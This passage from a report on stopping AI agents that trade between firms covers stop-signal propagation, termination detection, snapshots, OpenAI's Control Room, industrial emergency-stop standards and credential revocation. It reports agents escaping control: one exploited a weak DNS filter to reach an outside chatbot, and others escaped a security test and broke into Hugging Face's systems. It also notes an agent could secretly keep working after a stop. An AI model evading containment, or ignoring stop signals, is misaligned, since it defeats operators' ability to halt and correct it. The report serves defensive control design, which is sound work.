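### Messages in flight, unknown agents and restarts

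Even a signal that arrives promptly can leave part of the work running. Suppose it reaches the supplier's agent just after that agent has sent a booking request to the carrier. The supplier's agent stops, but the carrier then receives a request that looks normal and dispatches a truck.

Delegation makes it harder for a stop signal to reach every agent involved. The carrier may have passed the trip to a haulier unknown to the buyer and the supplier. If the carrier's agent then crashes and loses its record of that booking, no one in the chain can forward the stop to the haulier. An agent can also create new work while it is stopping, and that work may miss the signal. It should therefore refuse new tasks and stop delegating before it forwards the signal.

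Stopped agents can also restart. Many firms run software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and it may treat a deliberate stop as a crash. ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, tells administrators to stop the run first and then deactivate the trigger, so that the agent does not start again during the investigation. On T-Systems' platform, a user's next message after a cancellation starts a new conversation. The platform checks for cancellations only between steps, so an agent finishes its current step before stopping, even if that step is long.

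The number of agents also matters. Suppose an agent delegates to three others, each of these delegates to three more, and so on for four levels, giving 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 downstream agents. If each agent that receives the stop signal obeys and forwards it with probability 0.95, independently of the others, an agent at level *k* stops with probability 0.95 to the power *k*, because every agent above it must forward the signal.

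| Level | Agents | Expected number that stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 81 | 66.0 |
| All | 120 | 100.1 |

On average, 20 agents continue, and 15 of them are at the lowest level, where the issuer is least likely to know them. The number varies widely, however. If one agent at the first level fails, all 40 agents in its branch continue, and there is about a one in seven chance that at least one of the three first-level agents fails. The chance that all 120 agents stop is 0.2%.

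Raising the probability per agent to 0.99 brings the average number that stop to about 116, but all 120 stop in only 30% of cases. Sending the signal directly to every agent brings the average to 114 even at the original probability of 0.95, because one agent's failure no longer affects the others. But the issuer then needs the addresses of all 120, and a supplier may not want to reveal its subcontractors. In practice, failures will tend to cluster, since agents built with the same software can have the same defect.

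### Knowing when everything has stopped

After sending the signal, the issuer needs to find out whether any work remains. Asking each agent in turn can miss some. The carrier may truthfully answer that it is idle and then receive the supplier's last booking. If the supplier becomes idle before it is asked, it will also answer that it is idle, and the issuer will not learn of the carrier's new booking.

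In *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980), Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten presented a method for detecting when a distributed computation has finished. It applies to work that starts in one place and spreads as participants send each other tasks.

1. Each agent counts the tasks it has sent out for which it has not yet received an acknowledgement.
2. An idle agent that receives a task remembers the sender as its parent and holds back the acknowledgement.
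3. An agent that is already busy acknowledges every further task at once.
4. When an agent has finished its own work and its count is zero, it sends its parent the acknowledgement it held back.
5. When the agent that started everything has finished and its own count is zero, no work remains anywhere.

The method accounts for messages in transit because the sender counts a task as unfinished until it receives the acknowledgement. In the purchase, the supplier acknowledges the buyer's order only after the carrier has acknowledged the truck booking, and the carrier first waits for its haulier's acknowledgement. If a stop signal also prevents new tasks, the buyer can tell from these acknowledgements when all work in the chain has stopped.

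It also suits firms that keep their suppliers secret. Each agent needs to know only who gave it work and who it gave work to, so the buyer never learns the haulier's name. A central register of all delegated tasks would expose the entire supply chain to whoever runs the register, though it would be the obvious way to meet the tracking requirement of Tomašev and colleagues.

Dijkstra and Scholten assumed that messages arrive and that participants follow the rules. If the haulier's agent crashes before sending its acknowledgement, the buyer waits indefinitely, which is still better than receiving a false report that every agent has stopped. Leases can limit the wait, because once the longest lease in the chain has run out, every agent that respects its lease must have stopped, even if it has not answered. The method cannot detect an agent that acknowledges a task and secretly carries on.

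### A consistent record of the stopped transaction

The firms also need to know what state the transaction was in, but they can't all check their records at the same moment. Suppose the buyer records its balance just before paying 40,000 euros, and the payment provider records its own just after the money arrives. The two records then count the same 40,000 euros twice. If the buyer records its balance after paying and the provider does so before the money arrives, neither record includes the payment.

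K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport showed how to avoid this in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985). One participant records its state and immediately sends a message, called a marker, to everyone it deals with. A participant that receives its first marker records its state and sends markers onward before it sends anything else. It then logs the messages that were in flight, which are those that still arrive over each of its other connections before a marker does.

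In the purchase, a marker from the supplier may prompt the payment provider to record its state shortly before the buyer's 40,000 euros arrive. The buyer sent the money before its own marker, so the provider receives the money first and logs it as in flight, which keeps the total correct. The snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at one instant, but the transaction could have passed through it. If the snapshot shows that all agents have stopped and no work is in flight, that remains true until someone deliberately restarts them.

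This works only if each connection delivers messages in the order they were sent. Agents that send separate web requests can't assume this and would have to number their messages. All four firms must also be willing to share their parts of the record, at least with someone they all trust.

### What single firms have built

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November 2026, introduces a central service that tracks the work the company's models do in research and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35-second figure is one of the few published for how fast a working stop system acts.

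*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops researchers' jobs, such as training experiments and evaluations. Each job must first obtain an identifier from Control Room, and a job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case. The job attaches its identifier to every request for model output, and the inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop, Control Room denies permission. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers' own code varies widely and changes often, while nearly all of it depends on a small number of engines.

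Control Room works much like a short lease. The engines cache recent approvals to handle the volume of requests, and this caching causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. Raj reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room is fail-closed, so an outage stops all the research jobs that depend on it. OpenAI can accept this because the research that stops is its own. Rival firms that shared an issuer would find such an outage harder to accept.

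The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the exposure window. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the count starts when the stop order reaches Control Room, so it excludes the time taken to detect a problem and decide to stop the job. The job's own code may also keep running without model output. If a purchasing agent worked this way, its program could still send orders that the model had already written.

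In an earlier incident, in September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a weak filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The expected automatic stop did not happen, staff were unsure whether to end the run, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm. A faster switch would have helped little while staff were unsure whether to use it. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that OpenAI now lets its monitoring system order a stop in serious cases without waiting for a human.

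Clubic also notes that no independent body has published a check of the 35-second figure, and that Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. OpenAI can shut those services down separately. At launch, the block applied to experiments with OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days.

Security companies sell stop functions for the agents of other firms. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced its AI Kill Switch in early November as part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors agents in a company's systems. According to CrowdStrike's press release, an authorised administrator can terminate an agent, keep it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), however, reports that customers could at launch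 only block agents at the gateway through which they reach their language models. Controls on individual computers, cloud systems and identities were still in development. The press release gives no figure for the delay.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions several competing products, including one from Straiker that can suspend an agent or withdraw its access to particular tools, and one from Trust3 AI that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls too low. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Both tasks are harder between firms, because the dispatcher sees only bookings and has to infer which agent caused them.

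### Why none of this binds several operators

As of November 2026, none of the products and proposals described here was a stop signal that several operators had agreed to obey. OpenAI's own staff and monitoring systems operate Control Room, and the customer's administrators operate CrowdStrike's switch, but neither tool can stop a counterparty's agent.

Companies that provide language models have the closest thing to a common switch. If the buyer's and the supplier's agents depend on the same model, its provider can stop both by shutting the model down. But this is a power the provider has over its customers, not a signal the customers share. The provider can also shut the model down whether or not the agents are in a safe state to stop. For example, the supplier's agent might lose its model after booking the truck but before recording the booking, and nobody would then know there was a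 truck to cancel.

Government guidance has so far focused on what individual organisations can do. On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency joined Australia's cyber security agency and others in publishing "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" (NSA, 2026). The recommendations summarised by CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, include limiting what agents can access, monitoring them continuously and adding several layers of defence. A passage quoted by TinyFish, a company that publishes a newsletter on agents, advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains. A firm can follow all of this advice and still have no way to stop a counterparty's agent. US lawmakers were also pursuing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office,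 2026), an article on the congressman's website.

This gap is only partly technical. Operators may be reluctant to send a signal that halts their own sales, and a firm that obeys an outsider's signal takes a risk.

### Starting again

Resuming a paused agent is easy when one person can judge the whole case. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running agents can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

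Resuming work takes longer when a stop covers many different jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused every research-cluster run in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way of executing code fairly quickly, then examined the workloads one by one. The company says that the tighter security was a great burden and greatly delayed its research, even though it owned all the systems it had paused and needed no one else's consent.

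Four firms would have to do this together. In the case of the repeated orders, the buyer first repairs its stock database and confirms the repair. The firms then compare their records, ideally from a consistent snapshot, and the buyer states which one of the identical orders it wants. The supplier cancels the duplicates with the carrier. Every firm also has to discard the messages that queued up while its agents were stopped, or ask the senders to reconfirm them. Otherwise, the supplier's agent would begin processing the queued faulty orders once it restarted.

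The carrier's agent should probably restart first, then the supplier's, then the buyer's. If the buyer's agent started first, it would send orders to a supplier that could not answer. For the first hour, a human at the buyer's firm could approve each order, so that any fault the repair missed would show up after one order instead of nine.

Contract deadlines keep running during a stop. If a stop takes effect 45 minutes after the truck booking and lasts an hour, the carrier's free cancellation period ends while nobody is allowed to cancel. The buyer then owes 360 euros for each duplicate truck it cancels, unless the firms have agreed that a stop signal also pauses the cancellation period.

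## How factories make machines from different vendors obey one emergency stop

The supplier's workshop probably has the kind of shared stop that the four firms lack. Suppose its saw, the robot arm that loads metal bars into the saw, and the conveyor each come from a different manufacturer. If a worker's sleeve catches in the conveyor, a colleague presses one red button and all three machines stop. The manufacturers may be competitors that have never spoken to each other, but they follow common standards for what the button must do, and one firm is responsible for connecting it to every machine it covers.

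### What the button must do

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out the principles for emergency stops. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop function must always be available and override every other function, without disabling other protection such as the means of freeing a trapped person. Once triggered, the stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and no start command works on the stopped machines before then. The reset only permits a restart, which takes a separate command.

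Stopping must not create new hazards. A magnet that holds a workpiece, for example, may need to stay powered while everything around it stops.

ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. The engineers weighed them when they chose how each machine should stop. But the carrier's dispatcher would have to guess how much metal would be wasted, and who would pay for it, before halting the buyer's repeated orders.

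A machine's stop category determines how it stops. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What the control system does | Example in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | The conveyor coasts to a halt |
| 1 | Brakes the machine, then cuts the power | The arm slows down without throwing its bar |
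| 2 | Brakes the machine and keeps the power on | The arm holds its position while a worker clears a jam |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is for interruptions in normal operation.

After a safe stop, people can wrongly assume that a machine is safe to work on. *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), from the factory-network industry association PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, explains that in the past, pressing the emergency stop button disconnected the motor from its power supply, so a technician could replace the motor without risk of electric shock. Modern drives can hold a motor safely in place with the power on, so the technician has to switch the power off separately.

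Both standards change slowly. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) is the third edition of ISO 13850 and came up for periodic review in October 2025. The sixth edition of IEC 60204-1 dates from 2016, and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021) combines it with a later amendment. A seventh edition is in development.

### Who decides how far the button reaches

Every emergency stop button has a span of control, which ISO defines as the predetermined section of machinery that the button controls. If the span is too wide, pressing the button for a jam at the saw also halts a paint line in the next hall. If it is too narrow, the saw stops while the arm keeps pushing bars towards it.

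The saw's manufacturer can't settle this because it doesn't know what will stand next to the saw. Another standard, ISO 11161, therefore covers whole systems of linked machines. It gives a central role to the integrator, the firm that puts the system together and is responsible for its overall safety. The integrator may be an engineering company or the factory's owner. According to a catalogue summary of ISO (2007), the specification must document the system's boundaries, material flow, control architecture and the roles of integrator, user and suppliers. The integrator also defines task zones, the areas where people step in to inspect, set up or maintain something, and plans safeguards for each.

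In the supplier's workshop, the integrator might put the saw, the arm and the conveyor in one zone and the paint line in another. A button in the first zone would stop those three machines and leave the paint line running. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, another summary of the 2007 edition, lists rules for both stopping and restarting several machines. The restart needs planning because the arm should not deliver a bar before the saw is ready.

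A new edition of ISO 11161, due to replace the one from 2007, has been slow to arrive. In June 2026 ISO's *Safety of machinery* still listed it as a final draft awaiting approval, although the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2025), a draft for national adoption, had already referred to "ISO 11161:2025".

### How reliable the stop must be

Engineers quantify the chance that a safety function will fail when needed. IEC 61508, the basic standard for safety-related electronics, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. ISO 13849 uses performance levels from *a* to *e* and also covers hydraulic and mechanical parts. The level a function needs depends on how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it.

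For SIL 3, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 1,100 years of continuous operation. The limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor. To check that a safety function meets SIL 3, the integrator first finds the lowest level that any device in the chain supports, because the function can't normally exceed it. The integrator then adds up the failure rates. Suppose a light curtain, which detects a hand when it breaks a light beam, contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸, the drive 4 × 10⁻⁸ and the network 0.1 × 10⁻⁸. The sum, 7.1 × 10⁻⁸, is within the limit. If the integrator then fits a cheaper drive that supports only SIL 2, the function drops to SIL 2 even if the sum hardly changes.

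### A safety message on a network nobody trusts

For a long time, safety circuits had to use their own wires and relays because the standards did not allow them to rely on software or shared networks. PROFIsafe, first specified in 1999, sends safety messages between a safety controller and devices such as emergency stop buttons and motor drives over the same cable as ordinary factory data. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International counted more than 5 million installed PROFIsafe nodes by 2016.

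1. During set-up, the integrator gives the connection a codename that is unique in the network, and sets a watchdog time in milliseconds.
2. The controller and the device then exchange messages in a constant cycle, even when nothing is wrong. Each message contains the safety data, a byte for coordination and a 32-bit checksum.
3. Both sides generate the same sequence of monitoring numbers, starting from a value derived from the codename. The numbers never travel over the network. The sender includes the current one when it calculates the checksum, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the number it expects.
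4. A damaged, repeated or misdirected message therefore produces the wrong checksum, and the receiver does not accept it.
5. Each new valid message restarts the receiver's watchdog timer. If the timer runs out first, the receiver goes to its safe state.
6. After a communication error, a person usually has to acknowledge the fault before normal operation resumes.

In the safe state, fail-safe values, normally all zeros, replace the real data, and a zero switches a motor off. Some equipment, such as the ventilator of a burner, is more dangerous when it is off, so the protocol lets a device switch to a different safe state. Cutting the cable has the same effect as pressing the emergency stop button. The watchdog works like a very short lease, measured in milliseconds.

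Engineers call the network between the two ends a black channel because the safety calculation makes no assumptions about what happens inside it. It can be copper, optical fibre or wireless, and PROFIsafe's error detection works even if one bit in a hundred arrives wrong. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the remaining rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁹ per hour for any channel, less than 1% of the SIL 3 limit. Nobody has to certify every switch and cable for safety, because a bad network mostly causes unnecessary stops.

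Unnecessary stops are still a safety problem. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that frequent false alarms may tempt staff to tamper with the safety functions or remove them. If a stop signal shared between firms often fires for no reason, those firms should expect the same temptation.

The black channel protects against accidents in transmission, but not against attackers. An intruder who knew the codename and the settings could calculate a valid checksum, because the checksum is not a digital signature. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International therefore requires these networks to sit inside security zones, behind firewalls and encrypted connections. Agents that trade over the open internet have no such zone, so they would need digital signatures in addition to checksums and timers.

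The industry has not settled on a single protocol. SEW-Eurodrive, a maker of motor drives, offers safe communication over both PROFIsafe and its rival CIP Safety. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, part of OPC UA, a standard for communication between controllers, is also based on PROFIsafe's methods. A device from one maker works with a controller from another because both have passed the tests for the same protocol, so the integrator has to choose equipment that matches.

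### From stopping time to distance

A light curtain in front of the loading arm has to be far enough away that the arm stops before a hand can reach it. Calculating this distance starts with the time a signal takes to pass through every part of the chain. The figures here are invented, but PROFIBUS & PROFINET International describes the method.

| Part | Longest normal delay | Watchdog time | Difference |
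|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 15 ms | 25 ms | 10 ms |
| Network to controller | 10 ms | 40 ms | 30 ms |
| Safety controller | 20 ms | 40 ms | 20 ms |
| Network to drive | 10 ms | 40 ms | 30 ms |
| Drive | 15 ms | 25 ms | 10 ms |

The normal delays add up to 70 ms. A part might fail just when the stop is needed, and the system would detect the failure only when that part's watchdog ran out. The method allows for one such failure at a time, so the designer adds the largest difference between any part's watchdog time and its normal delay, 30 ms, and gets a response time of 100 ms. If the arm then needs 140 ms to brake, the total stopping time is 240 ms.

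PROFIBUS & PROFINET International assumes that a hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second. The minimum distance is then

*2 m/s × 0.24 s = 0.48 m*

This holds for a curtain fine enough to detect a single finger, and a coarser one has to be further away. The 2 m/s figure comes from a European standard, EN 999, which ISO 13855 has since replaced, so the designer of a real workshop should use the newer rules. Every extra 10 ms of stopping time adds 2 cm to the distance. A longer watchdog time prevents false stops on a poor network, but it takes up more floor space.

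The supplier could plan its orders in the same way, using time instead of distance. In the repeated-orders case, the stop came 36 minutes after the first faulty order, but the supplier began cutting metal for each order after 30 minutes. If it had waited 40 minutes, it would have wasted no metal. The longer wait would delay every order by ten minutes, much as a light curtain placed farther from a machine takes up floor space every day.

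### Mobile robots from several makers

Suppose the supplier also uses mobile robots from different makers to carry finished parts to the loading dock. One fleet control system can direct all of them through VDA 5050, an interface that the German car industry association (VDA) developed with the mechanical engineering association (VDMA). Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* describes an April 2024 test in Dortmund in which eight robots from different manufacturers moved around a 500-square-metre field together.

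VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026, version 3.0.0) requires every robot to support the command `cancelOrder`. A robot that receives it must try to stop as soon as possible, although one that follows fixed lines may have to continue to the next suitable point on its route. The robot drops the actions it has not started and finishes any action under way that it can't cancel. The command's status stays at "RUNNING" until all movement and all actions have ended, then changes to "FINISHED". The buyer could benefit from such a rule in A2A, where the supplier may report "canceled" before it has released the truck.

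This is still not an emergency stop, and VDA states that the document should not be treated as a safety standard. The robots have to meet safety standards separately.

| | `cancelOrder` | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | The fleet control system | A person at the machine |
| If the message gets lost | The robot carries on | The watchdog stops the machine |
| Actions under way | Some run to their end | Dangerous movements stop |
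| Afterwards | The robot is ready for new orders | The machine waits for a reset and a new start command |

Orders and cancellations can be lost because VDA has them sent on a best-effort basis, without confirmation from the network. A robot that loses its connection continues its order up to the last released node, the furthest point on its route that fleet control has approved so far.

The released route works like a lease measured in distance, and firms could adapt the idea for a purchase. The buyer would release the order in stages, first buying the metal, then cutting it, then trucking it. If the buyer's agent stopped responding, the supplier would finish the current stage and wait. A released stage is easier to agree on than a lease in seconds because it ends at a point where stopping makes sense. Waiting for each release can delay a good order, as can any pause before cutting.

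### The legal duty

Standards such as ISO 13850 are voluntary, but European law requires most machines to have an emergency stop. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, exempts hand-held machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Machinery that reaches the EU market before then must comply with a 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Under that directive, a machine that follows the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements.

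The new regulation treats a group of machines as machinery itself if they function together as an integral whole. The stop controls of machines designed to work together must also be able to stop all related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. A lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a machine must still be able to stop if the connection fails after someone has given the stop command.

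If a machine has several control positions, the regulation also requires that using one block the others, except for their stop controls. A person at any position can therefore stop the machine, even while someone is running it from another.

A European Union regulation extends these rules to machines whose control systems change their own behaviour, for instance by learning. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The regulation applies the principle of the emergency stop only to AI systems that control a machine with at least one moving part. It covers the supplier's saw and loading arm, but not the agent that accepts orders for them.

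### What would work between software agents

The black channel is the most useful idea to copy. The makers of the saw and the arm agree on a small safety message and keep everything else private, which suits A2A agents that don't reveal their tools or plans. A stop message could travel inside A2A or MCP traffic, just as a PROFIsafe message travels inside ordinary factory data. The firms would have to trust only the two ends, not the network between them.

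Zones would also carry over. The buyer and the supplier could agree that one signal halts orders for custom parts and another halts all dealings, so that a misread drawing does not block a delivery of spare screws. The separate reset is even easier to adopt. After a stop, the buyer would confirm that its stock database is correct. This would only allow orders again, and placing one would take a second decision. The stop categories could also be useful, for example when the supplier's agent has booked a truck but not yet recorded the booking. A category 0 stop would kill the agent's process and leave the booking unrecorded. A category 1 stop would let the agent record the booking before losing its access. A category 2 stop would pause the agent with its access intact, so it could still cancel the truck.

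The integrator is much harder to replace. In a workshop, one firm sets the boundaries and tests the stop before work starts, and the site's owner can refuse a machine that doesn't comply. The four firms in the purchase have no such owner, and the carrier may bring in a haulier after the order has begun. A marketplace or a very large buyer could take on the role for everyone who trades with it, but this would give it a great deal of power over them.

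Factories also have the advantage that stopping is usually safe. In a purchase, stopping can be the worse choice once cutting has begun, because finishing the parts may cost less than leaving the metal half-cut. Machine builders can handle exceptions such as the burner's ventilator, but they work with fixed equipment whose behaviour they know in advance.

A factory can let anyone on the floor press the emergency stop without a password because the person pressing it can usually see the danger, and others can see who pressed it. The carrier's dispatcher sees only a list of bookings, and a message on the internet may come from someone with no connection to the purchase.

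Certification may be the greatest difference between factory machines and AI agents. It would be difficult to show that a language model fails to stop on command less than once in ten million hours, especially if its provider replaces the model every few months. But machine builders don't certify the ordinary control program to that level either, because they put the stop into a small, separate part that works even if the rest has failed. For the purchase, this part should sit outside the agents, for example in the payment provider's software, where a simple rule can block a transfer whatever the buyer's agent sends.

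Both ISO 13850 and the European Union's Machinery Regulation treat the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, or in the EU's words, "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the designer usually tries to remove the hazard first, then adds guards and other protective measures, and finally warns users about the risk that remains. A buyer that followed this order would start by limiting what its agent can spend. If large repeat orders had required human approval, the dispatcher would not have needed a stop signal.

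## Revocable credentials and agent identifiers

A rule in the payment provider's software can block a faulty transfer only if the software can identify the agent requesting it and check whether that agent still has permission to pay. The agent proves both with a credential, a piece of data from an issuer that the provider trusts. Revoking the credential doesn't affect the agent itself, only the result that the supplier and the payment provider get when they next check the credential, so a firm that checks once an hour may learn of a revocation an hour late.

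### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Many online services manage permissions with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets software use an account without knowing its password. Suppose one identity company runs an authorisation server for the four firms in the purchase.

1. A manager at the buyer logs in to the server and approves a grant, such as the right to order parts from the supplier.
2. The server gives the buyer's agent an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token that lasts for months.
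3. The agent attaches the access token to every order, and the supplier's system checks it.
4. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the server and receives a new access token.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a way to end this cycle early. The buyer's software sends a token to a revocation address on the server, which checks that the token belongs to that software and then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. If a server can do both, revoking the refresh token should also end every access token from the same grant. Otherwise the agent can keep ordering until its current access token expires. If the buyer revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can use it to get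 a new access token. The buyer should therefore revoke the refresh token.

The server's reply is a weak confirmation because the server sends the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one it doesn't recognise. Staff who paste in the wrong token during an emergency will believe they have stopped the agent. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the mechanism mainly for tidying up after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, not as a defence against stolen tokens.

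Ordinary token revocation works one token at a time, and only for the software that received the token. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a security tool or an outside identity provider ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. That would help a security team that doesn't know which tokens a faulty agent holds. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and this version was due to expire on 29 August 2026.

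### Checking a token offline

Some access tokens are meaningless strings that the supplier has to look up with the issuer. Self-contained tokens carry the agent's permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature, all of which the supplier can check offline. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, explains why self-contained tokens are hard to revoke. The signature proves that the issuer made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the issuer still stands by it. To learn that a token has been revoked, the supplier needs newer information than the token contains.

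Suppose the buyer has a second agent that restocks screws and gloves, placing 10 small orders a minute, and the buyer revokes its access just after it has fetched a new token. The number of orders that still get through is at most

*orders after revocation = orders per minute × minutes left on the token*

That is 600 orders with 60-minute tokens and 50 with 5-minute tokens. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the averages are 300 and 25.

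Shorter token lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. An agent needs 12 tokens an hour if each lasts five minutes, compared with one if each lasts an hour, so an issuer serving 10,000 agents with five-minute tokens must issue 120,000 an hour, or about 33 a second. A server failure that lasts longer than five minutes also locks out every agent.

### Asking the issuer about every order

Instead of waiting for a token to expire, the supplier can check it with the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this check. The supplier sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies that it is active or inactive. The server should not say why a token is inactive, so the supplier can't tell revocation from ordinary expiry.

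If the supplier checks the credential with the identity company before accepting each order, a revocation stops all orders except those already accepted. For the restocking agent, this takes 600 queries an hour, and each order has to wait for an answer. The identity company also learns when and how often the buyer orders from the supplier, and could use this to estimate how busy the buyer's factory is.

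Richer lets the supplier reuse an answer for a while, but not after the token expires. Reusing each answer for five minutes cuts the 600 queries to 12 but lets up to 50 orders through after a revocation. He suggests turning caching off for sensitive uses.

Caching delays add up when firms pass answers along. Suppose the identity company's answer reaches the supplier through an industry gateway and then a marketplace. If all three receivers keep the answer for five minutes, the supplier may act on information that is 15 minutes old, and the restocking agent can place 150 orders after its revocation. To prevent this, the identity company can timestamp its original answer, and every firm can count the five minutes from that time. This keeps the limit for the whole chain at five minutes but requires more frequent queries.

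### Status lists

The buyer could state what its agent may order in a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement that the agent keeps and shows to others. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines a status list for these credentials, which lets the supplier check a credential's status without telling the issuer which credential it is checking.

1. The issuer gives each credential a random position in a long row of bits and writes that position into the credential.
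2. A 0 at that position means that the credential stands, and a 1 means that the issuer has revoked it.
3. The issuer signs the whole row and publishes it.
4. The supplier downloads the row and looks up the agent's position.

The list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials. The issuer can see that someone has downloaded the list, but not which credential they looked up. A buyer that publishes a list for only its own 12 agents gets little privacy from this, because any download shows that someone is dealing with that buyer. Small firms would do better to share a list.

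Longley and colleagues distinguish revocation, which is permanent, from suspension, which the issuer can lift. A buyer could suspend its agent's credential while staff check the stock database, and revoke it only if someone has stolen the agent's key. Someone other than the issuer may control the list of suspended and revoked credentials, so a buyer could let a security company suspend its agents at night.

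*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) applies the same idea to other kinds of token, including OAuth access tokens. In November 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, had approved the draft and was editing it for publication.

The list includes a recommended wait before the supplier fetches a new one. If the issuer publishes a list every five minutes and recommends a five-minute wait, a supplier that counts from the download can miss a revocation for almost 10 minutes, because the list may be nearly five minutes old when it is fetched and is then used for five more. Counting from the time the issuer signed the list cuts the maximum delay to about five minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the download because it spreads the load on the server, and reserve counting from the signing time for critical uses,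 which probably include an order for 40,000 euros.

By default, a status list shows only current statuses. If the buyer revokes its agent's credential at 10:05 and the two firms later disagree about an order from 10:04, the list can't show what the supplier could have known when the order was placed. Looker and colleagues define an optional lookup of past statuses but advise most issuers against it for privacy reasons. The supplier can protect itself by storing the signed list it relied on when it accepted the order.

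### Events pushed to every receiver

The supplier has to initiate all of these checks. With the Shared Signals Framework, the issuer instead notifies the supplier as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, approved the final version in September 2025, together with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the events. The supplier first creates a stream with the issuer. According to Identiverse's *CAEP Deep Dive* (2023), the issuer then pushes signed events over it or lets the supplier collect them, and the supplier acknowledges each one.

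CAEP has an event for reporting a revoked session, and the OpenID Foundation intends the profile for "human or robotic users". The foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) lets the sender of the event include a time and a reason for the receiver's administrators. When the buyer revokes its agent, the identity company could alert the supplier, the carrier and the payment provider within seconds, and each would then decide how far to restrict the agent.

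Each sender and receiver must set up their stream beforehand. Connecting 500 firms directly to each other would mean setting up 124,750 pairs, whereas a central hub would need only 500 connections. The supplier can't tell when an event has failed to reach it, so short-lived tokens are a sensible backstop.

| Method | Orders after revocation, at 10 a minute | Running cost per agent | What the issuer learns |
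|---|---|---|---|
| Offline check, 60-minute token | Up to 600 | 1 new token an hour | That the agent is active |
| Offline check, 5-minute token | Up to 50 | 12 new tokens an hour | That the agent is active |
| Query for every order | Almost none | 600 queries an hour | When the buyer orders, and from whom |
| Query with a 5-minute cache | Up to 50 | 12 queries an hour | Roughly when the buyer orders, and from whom |
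| Status list, new every 5 minutes | Up to 50 or 100 | 12 downloads an hour, shared by all agents on the list | That the supplier uses the list |
| Pushed event | Almost none if it arrives | One stream for each receiver | Which firms to notify |

### What happened with web certificates

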